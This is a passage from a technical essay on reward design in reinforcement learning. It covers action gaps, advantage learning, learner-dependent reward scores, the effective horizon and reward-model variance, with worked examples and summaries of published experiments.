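They also prove a lower bound for tasks in which optimal policies visit every state with some probability. If the rewards have Gaussian noise and no state's optimal value exceeds 1, any algorithm that does well on all such tasks must have a regret of at least about log K times the sum of 1/gap. Ordinary gaps therefore matter in states that good policies visit. On the 60-cell chain, an agent that starts at the left end has to pass through the cell with the smallest gap, so the return gap of going left there is no larger than the ordinary gap.

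A reward designer can use return gaps to justify ignoring small gaps outside the critical region, but only if success means collecting reward. If the experimenter counts correct actions instead, the smallest gap is the safer summary, because an ε-greedy learner's random moves keep taking it into states like s₂, where wrong preferences count against it. StrongEuler's bound also doesn't apply to plain Q-learning.

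### Enlarging the gap without changing the reward

Rewards that differ in their gaps usually differ in other ways too, such as how optimistic an initial value table of zeros is. The closest thing to an experiment on the gap alone is *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016), which kept the reward fixed and enlarged the gaps by changing the learner's update rule.

The first rule, the consistent Bellman operator, changes the update for actions that lead back to the same state. The ordinary update assumes that the agent will then take the best action, while the new one assumes that it will repeat the same action. In the paper's example, an agent can eat cake for an immediate reward of 1, but each time it does, it moves to a bad state with probability 0.5. Under the ordinary update, abstaining is better by only ε, because the value of eating assumes that the agent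 eats once and then stops. The new update assumes that the agent keeps eating until it reaches the bad state, which increases the gap to ε/(1 − γ/2), or about 1.8ε at a discount factor of 0.9.

A more general rule adapts an older method of Baird's called *advantage learning*. It computes the ordinary update target and then subtracts

α·[ max_b Q(s,b) − Q(s,a) ],

where α is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. (This α is not the learning rate.) The subtraction is zero for the action that currently looks best and lowers the values of the others. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the greedy policy still becomes optimal in the end when a table stores the values exactly. They prove the same for any rule whose result lies between the ordinary update and the advantage-learning update.

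If advantage learning turns an action gap g into G, then G = g + αG, so G = g/(1 − α). Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya (2017) prove this formula in *Unifying Value Iteration, Advantage Learning, and Dynamic Policy Programming* and confirm it numerically on an 11-state chain. With α = 0.9, every gap becomes ten times as large. Because the factor is the same in every state, advantage learning enlarges the gaps without changing their evenness, as measured by the action-gap deviation.

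In the three-cell corridor, setting α = 0.9 raises the goal reward's gaps from 0.081 and 0.171 to 0.81 and 1.71, the same as the step cost's gaps. But this doesn't help a learner whose entries all start at zero until it first reaches the goal, because the subtracted term is zero while the entries are equal.

In a 2016 study, Bellemare and colleagues tested advantage learning with DQN on 60 Atari games. Advantage learning scored significantly better than the ordinary update on 37 games and worse on one. A variant that also favours repeating actions was better on 35 and worse on one. The median improvement in score was 8.4% for advantage learning and 9.1% for the variant, and the mean improvements were 27.0% and 32.5%. These results show that a small change to the update rule could make a large difference to scores, but not that the larger action gap was responsible.

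### Did the larger gap cause the improvement?

Bellemare and colleagues had already hypothesized another explanation, that larger gaps reduce Q-learning's bias toward overestimating values. Q-learning tends to overestimate because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates, and the bias is greatest when those estimates are close together. Their modified learners produced lower, more realistic values.

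Later work explains the gains by how errors combine over time. In *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning*, Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2020) add a multiple of the logarithm of the learner's own action probability to each reward. Advantage learning is a limiting case of this method. They show that the method implicitly penalizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between successive policies. When α, which scales the added term, is at its maximum of 1, the bound on the loss depends on the average of all past errors, so positive and negative errors can cancel, whereas the corresponding bound for ordinary value iteration adds up the sizes of the errors. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (2022) also describes this averaging as a crucial property of the method.

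Vieillard and colleagues list the larger gap as a separate benefit, but the same parameter α controls both effects. They also say the gap grows by a factor of (1 + α)/(1 − α). This appears to be a mistake, because applying their update to a task with a single state gives 1/(1 − α), which agrees with Kozuno and colleagues.

A task with a single state also shows that the larger gap may contribute little. Suppose the learner samples both actions in every round. Let x be the difference between their sampled rewards and D the difference between their table entries. Advantage learning with full updates changes D to x + αD. Ordinary Q-learning with a learning rate of 1 − α changes it to (1 − α)x + αD. If both start from zero, the first D is always 1/(1 − α) times the second. With α = 0.9 the gap is ten times as large, but the same action has the higher entry in both tables in every round. Advantage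 learning is more reliable here than full updates without it because it retains information from earlier samples, which a lower learning rate does equally well.

With many states, the methods differ because a low learning rate also slows the spread of value from state to state. Advantage learning still applies the full update to the action that currently looks best. This could help, but the benefit would come from the update rule, not the size of the gap.

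Enlarging the gap can even slow learning. In *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning*, Zhang, Gan and Tan (2022) tested three update rules on the 11-state chain, with values stored in a table and exact knowledge of the task. The reward is 1 on the right side and −1 on the left, except at the left end, where it is 3, so moving left is optimal everywhere. Their clipped rule enlarges a gap only when the two actions' values are already close.

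| Update rule | Average gap after convergence | Iterations to the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.65 | 78 |
| Clipped advantage learning | 15.71 | 113 |
| Advantage learning | 163.33 | 138 |

The rule with the largest gap was the slowest. Early on, moving right looks better because its rewards arrive sooner, so advantage learning pushes down the value of moving left. The learner has to undo this once information about the reward of 3 arrives. Zhang and colleagues prove a loss bound with an extra term for each iteration in which the best action doesn't look best.

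Exact updates have no noise to average out, so this experiment shows the drawback of advantage learning without its main benefit. Kozuno and colleagues trained tabular learners from experience on the same chain, using a softened version of the rule. Learners with α = 0.8 did better than those using ordinary updates, but learners with α = 1 learned slowly. They still preferred the wrong action in many states after 2,500 episodes, because the very large gap made early mistakes hard to correct.

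These experiments show that a larger gap in the learner's table isn't enough to speed learning. They are weaker evidence about rewards, because advantage learning enlarges whatever difference is in the learner's current estimates, right or wrong. A designer can enlarge the correct difference from the start by adding k times the optimal advantage to the reward. This leaves the best actions' values unchanged and multiplies every gap by 1 + k. With k = 9, the gaps match those of advantage learning with α = 0.9, but the added term never favours a wrong action.

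Even this wouldn't isolate the size of the gap, because the added term also makes the difference between actions visible in the immediate reward. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could compare this reward with one that has the original gaps but the same immediate difference between actions. Potential-based shaping can produce such a reward only when k is at most about 1, because if the immediate difference exceeds the full gap, later rewards must partly offset it.

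## Should the gap be measured for the optimal policy or the learner's own?

The action gap measures how much better the best action is than the alternatives if the agent plays perfectly afterwards. A beginner doesn't play perfectly, so the best action for an expert can be the worst one for a beginner. Policy gradient methods learn from the results of their current behaviour, so the gap under the learner's own policy determines which action they move towards. But a score based on that gap changes whenever the learner's policy changes.

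### An action that pays off only with skill

Suppose an agent starts at a fork. The short route ends the episode with a reward of 0.3. The long route passes three junctions with two exits each, and gives a reward of 1 if the agent picks the right exit at all three. A wrong exit ends the episode with no reward. Without discounting, the long route is worth 1 to an agent that always picks the right exit, so the action gap at the fork is 0.7. An agent that picks exits at random succeeds one time in eight, so the long route is worth 0.125 to it and the short route is better by 0.175. If the short route gave 0.125, the two routes would be worth the same to this agent.

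A policy gradient learner that starts by choosing at random therefore moves the wrong way at first. With exact gradients and small steps, its probability of taking the long route falls from 50% to about 38%. That probability starts to rise only when the learner picks the right exit about 67% of the time, because 0.67³ is about 0.3.

Q-learning avoids part of this problem because it uses the highest entry in the next state, not the average result of its own choices. But the short route's reward still slows it down. Take an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1, a learning rate of 1 and a table of zeros. Once it has tried the short route, it takes the long one in only 5% of episodes, and it needs about 280 episodes on average before its table favours the long route. If the short route gave no reward, it would need about 30. The action gap at the fork would then be 1 instead of 0.7, a much smaller change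 than the roughly ninefold difference in learning time.

Potential-based shaping can't remove the reversed gap. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, shaping lowers the values of all actions in a state by the same amount under any policy, not just the optimal one. But shaping can make the right difference appear earlier. In this example, the optimal-advantage reward is −0.7 for the short route, −1 for a wrong exit and 0 for everything else. The table shows how far ahead the long route is at the fork when we count only the immediate reward and the next h rewards.

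| Reward | Choices at the junctions | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Always right | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Original | Random | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.175 |
| Optimal advantage | Always right | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Optimal advantage | Random | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.175 |

With the optimal-advantage reward, the long route has the higher immediate reward whatever the agent does later. A beginner that looks further ahead also counts the penalties for its own future mistakes, and at h = 2 these outweigh the difference in immediate reward at the fork. An early advantage therefore matters more for a beginner than for an expert.

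### A score that depends on the learner

*Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla) replaces EXPRD's score with one that depends on the learner's current policy. The teacher knows the original reward and a target policy, usually an optimal one. In each round the teacher chooses a reward function, and the learner uses it to update its policy.

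At the lower level of the teacher's problem, the learner updates its policy by training on the reward. At the upper level, the teacher looks for the reward that makes the updated policy as good as possible. The teacher measures this by averaging the original advantages of the actions the updated policy picks in the states that the target policy visits. If the target policy is optimal, this average can't exceed zero.

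Solving the problem directly would require running the learner on every candidate reward. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla avoid this by analysing a very simple learner. It keeps one number θ(s,a) for every state and action and picks actions with probability proportional to exp(θ(s,a)). It then takes a single policy gradient step, counting only the rewards up to h steps ahead. Two effects determine how much a reward helps this learner:

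- The step changes θ(s,a) in proportion to how often the learner takes action a in state s, times A_h(s,a). This is the action's h-step advantage under the new reward when the learner follows its own policy.
- Raising θ(s,a) improves the policy in proportion to how often the target policy visits s, times the learner's probability of taking a, times the amount by which a's original advantage exceeds the learner's average in s.

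Multiplying the two effects and adding up over all states and actions gives the score

Σ d_T(s) · d_L(s) · π(a|s)² · [A_T(s,a) − Ā_T(s)] · A_h(s,a).

Here d_T(s) and d_L(s) are how often the target policy and the learner visit s, π(a|s) is the learner's probability of taking a in s, A_T is the target policy's advantage in the original task, and Ā_T(s) is the average of A_T over the learner's actions in s. The formula is an approximation for small steps because it treats the second effect as constant during the update.

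In practice the paper counts only the immediate reward, so A_h(s,a) is the reward for a minus the learner's average reward in s. The paper labels this case h = 1, but its formula sums rewards from step 0 to step h, so the label should be h = 0.

The connection with the action gap is easiest to see in a state with two actions. Let g be the original gap, r the difference between the two immediate rewards under the new reward function, and p the probability that the learner picks the target action. The state then contributes

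2 · d_T(s) · d_L(s) · p²(1 − p)² · g · r

to the score. A large immediate gap r still raises the score, but it counts for more where mistakes are costly, where both policies go often, and where the learner is undecided. The factor p²(1 − p)² is highest at p = 0.5. It falls to about an eighth of its maximum at p = 0.1 and to less than a six-hundredth at p = 0.01.

A state where the learner is almost sure of the wrong action therefore counts as little as one where it is almost sure of the right action. This is accurate for a single policy gradient step, which hardly changes a learner that is nearly certain. But a teacher who plans many rounds ahead might want to start with the states where the learner is almost sure of the wrong action.

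To preserve the target behaviour, the teacher also requires that no action's advantage under the target policy exceed its value in the original task, so no gap can shrink. This requirement also applies when two actions are equally good, which closes a loophole in EXPRD's condition.

### A theorem for a very simple learner

Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla prove that the learner reaches the target policy in a number of rounds proportional to the number of actions, but only in an idealized setting. The learner considers only the immediate reward, knows it exactly, and picks at random among the actions with the highest reward. The teacher can give each state and action any reward between −Rmax and Rmax, and doesn't have to keep the target policy optimal along the way.

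The rewards that maximize the score are always at one of these limits. While the learner chooses evenly among some of the actions, those better than its average get Rmax and those worse get −Rmax. The learner drops the worse ones, which raises its average, so more actions fall below it in the next round.

Suppose the advantages of four actions are 0, −1, −3 and −9. Their average is −3.25, so the learner drops only the last action in the first round. The average then rises to −1.33, so the learner drops the action with advantage −3 in the second round and the one with −1 in the third. If all three wrong actions had an advantage of −1, the learner would drop them all in one round.

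The proof appears to have a gap. Once the learner has dropped an action, the action's probability is zero and the score no longer depends on its reward. The proof assumes that the teacher keeps the penalty on that action, but the formula for the best reward sets the action's reward back to Rmax. In the example, the learner would then keep swapping the actions with advantages of −3 and −9 forever and never drop the one with −1. Keeping old penalties in place fixes this. The theorem also needs both policies to visit every state, because the score does not depend on the rewards in any state that either policy never reaches.

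Even with these repairs, the theorem doesn't show that adapting the reward helps, because a fixed reward of Rmax for the target action and −Rmax for the others would teach this learner in one round. Adapting can help only if the learner changes more gradually or the teacher can't set every reward separately.

The theorem implies that the learner ends up with the actions that have the highest advantage under the target policy, which makes it at least as good as that policy. A teacher who doesn't know the optimal policy could therefore use a mediocre one as the target and still train a learner that does better.

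### Rooms and a line with a key

The experiments used REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that follows them. The tasks were variants of the four-room grid and the line with a key from the EXPRD experiments, with episodes of at most 30 steps. To keep the rewards readable, the teacher had to give groups of states the same rewards, which left 40 values to choose in the rooms and 15 on the line.

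Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla compared the adaptive reward with the original reward, with EXPRD's reward, and with one that meets the constraints but doesn't maximize any score. In one set of runs, the learner started with random choices. In another, it started from one of five policies with a 50% chance of a wrong action at the openings between rooms, or a 70% chance in various states on the line. They averaged results over 40 runs in the rooms and 30 on the line.

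Learners converged considerably faster with the adaptive reward than with any other. In the rooms, the difference was greater with the varied learners, where we would expect adapting to matter most. The results are learning curves and don't include the number of episodes each learner needed.

The comparison can't separate the benefit of adapting the reward from the benefit of using a different score. That would require a reward that maximizes the new score for the initial policy and then stays fixed. One additional test comes close. The teacher normally updated the reward every 5 episodes, and the learner updated its policy every 2. When the teacher waited 100 or 1,000 episodes instead, the results varied less and overall performance stayed the same, so frequent updates don't seem necessary.

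The size of the rewards may also explain part of the lead. The adaptive score keeps rising as the differences between rewards grow, whereas the hinge in EXPRD stops rising at the original gap. The adaptive teacher assigned large rewards early in training, and REINFORCE takes larger steps when rewards are larger, unless the experimenter lowers its learning rate.

Making the score depend on the learner has several drawbacks. Unlike the action gap, the adaptive score requires the learner's probability of every action in every state, which is hard to obtain if the learner is a person. The teacher has to solve a new optimization problem for each update, and a reward that is good for one learner may be bad for another. Changing the reward during training could also make learning unstable, and Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla say there is little theory about this. Devidze also developed a method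 that needs no teacher, in which the agent designs its own rewards as it learns.

### Gaps under a random policy

A fixed score can still allow for a beginner's mistakes if it is calculated for an agent that acts at random. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested this idea on 155 deterministic tasks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen video games and 33 MiniGrid gridworlds. They listed every state and transition in each task, so they could calculate its action values exactly.

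In 104 of the tasks, always picking the action with the highest value under the random policy is optimal. PPO, a widely used policy gradient method with a neural network, found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of these tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

The size of the gap matters too, because a learner has to estimate these values from samples. Laidlaw and colleagues analyse an algorithm that chooses one action at a time. It tries every sequence of k actions, follows each sequence with random actions until the episode ends, and repeats this m times. It then adopts the first action of the sequence with the highest average return and goes on to the next step. In a task with A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes

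T² · A^k · m = T² · A^H steps, where H = k + log_A(m).

The *effective horizon* is the smallest H with which the algorithm has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The gap enters through m. For a given k, the relevant gap is the one for an agent that plans its first k actions as well as possible and acts randomly after that. If rewards aren't negative, the number of repetitions needed is at most proportional to

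Q · V* / gap²,

up to a logarithmic factor, where Q is the value of the action with random play after the planned steps and V* is the optimal value of the state. Since the variance of the return is never more than Q · V*, this is the earlier sampling formula, n = 8σ²/g², with a different gap.

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, use a simpler version, k + log_A(1/gap²), with the smallest gap over all states. At the fork, the long route looks worse than the short one for k = 1 and k = 2. It looks better by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for k = 3, and by the full 0.7 for k = 4. The total number of samples required is proportional to A^k/gap², which is 200 for k = 3 and about 33 for k = 4. Planning one more step doubles the number of sequences, but the total still falls because a larger gap can be detected with fewer samples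 per sequence.

The gap can depend heavily on the choice of policy. Suppose only one sequence of 20 actions, with two choices at each step, leads to a reward of 1. The optimal action gap at the start is 1, the largest possible, while the gap under the random policy is about 0.000002. The effective horizon is then roughly as long as the episode, which correctly indicates that the task is very hard for an agent that explores at random.

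Delaying rewards, however, doesn't lengthen the effective horizon. The effective horizon is short when every optimal action earns 1, and it stays the same if the agent receives the whole sum at the end of the episode, because the algorithm adds up the rewards of complete episodes. The same delay would increase Laud and DeJong's reward horizon to the length of the episode.

### Predicting how much experience deep learners need

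Laidlaw and colleagues compared how well the effective horizon and other measures rank the tasks by the number of steps PPO and DQN needed. The table gives the rank correlations for only the tasks that the learner solved.

| Measure | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Planning window that ignores later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Episodes a random agent needs to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 |
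| States × actions × steps per episode | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Worst case for the number of actions and steps | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The effective horizon best predicted both learners' results, about as well as each learner's results predicted the other's (a correlation of 0.77). The planning window, which is closely related to the reward horizon, came second. But these correlations compare tasks that differ in size and length as well as in reward, whereas a reward designer needs to know which of several rewards is learned fastest in one task.

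Laidlaw and colleagues ran a better test for this purpose on 77 versions of the MiniGrid tasks with shaped rewards. They predicted how much shaping would change the number of steps needed, then compared this with the actual change. For PPO, a policy gradient method, the effective horizon, which reflects the gap under a random policy, was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.48 against 0.20 for the planning window. The planning window, which reflects how early the rewards identify the best action, was better for the Q-learner DQN, at 0.70 against 0.35. This agrees with the tabular experiments, where Q-learners benefited greatly from early advantages.

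The effective horizon H leaves out the benefit of seeing the difference between actions earlier. If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, shaping changes all returns from a given state by the same amount, so the algorithm makes the same choices and H stays the same. H can change only if an episode ends in a state with a nonzero potential, for instance because of a time limit.

Laidlaw and colleagues later made the 155 tasks random by adding a 25% chance at each step that the agent repeats its previous action. In more than half of them, choosing actions by their values under the random policy still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return. They then trained a neural network with a version of their algorithm designed for random tasks. This version solved 69 tasks, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN, and the number of steps it needed had a rank correlation of 0.83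 with the number PPO needed. These results are only indirect evidence about gaps, because they compare algorithms rather than test the formula.

### Reward variance in language models

Researchers who train language models use a related measure that depends on the current policy. A reward model, usually a neural network trained on human preferences, grades the language model's answers, and a policy gradient method makes highly graded answers more likely. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the variance of the grades over the answers that the language model currently gives to a prompt, which is half the average squared difference between the grades of two such answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000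 raises this lower bound tenfold.

Like the action gap, reward variance measures how clearly the reward separates the possible answers, and it is meaningful only when all rewards are on the same scale. It doesn't measure whether the best answers get the highest rewards, and it gives almost no weight to answers the model rarely produces. For example, with two possible answers whose rewards differ by r, the variance is p(1 − p)r², where p is the probability of one of them.

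Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters with each of six reward models. After one pass through the prompts, ordering the reward models by variance gave the same ranking as ordering them by how much the training reward had increased. The rank correlation between the variance and the increase in the "true" reward, which they measured with another reward model, was 0.71. A reward model that ranked all answers correctly but had low variance led to slower progress than less accurate ones. When they repeated the comparison with other language models, the best reward model wasn't always the same.

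*Prompt replay* (2026) applies similar reasoning to questions with right or wrong answers. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), so the upper limit on the improvement from one step is highest for questions the model gets right half the time.

High variance doesn't guarantee that the learner moves in the right direction, though. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a policy can stall near a bad answer whose reward is above the model's current average but below the reward for the best answer. The short route at the fork is such an answer, since its reward is 0.3 and a random agent earns about 0.21 on average. Raising the short route's reward from 0 to 0.3 slightly increases the variance of a random agent's returns, from 0.059 to 0.062, but makes a policy gradient learner move away from the long route at first.
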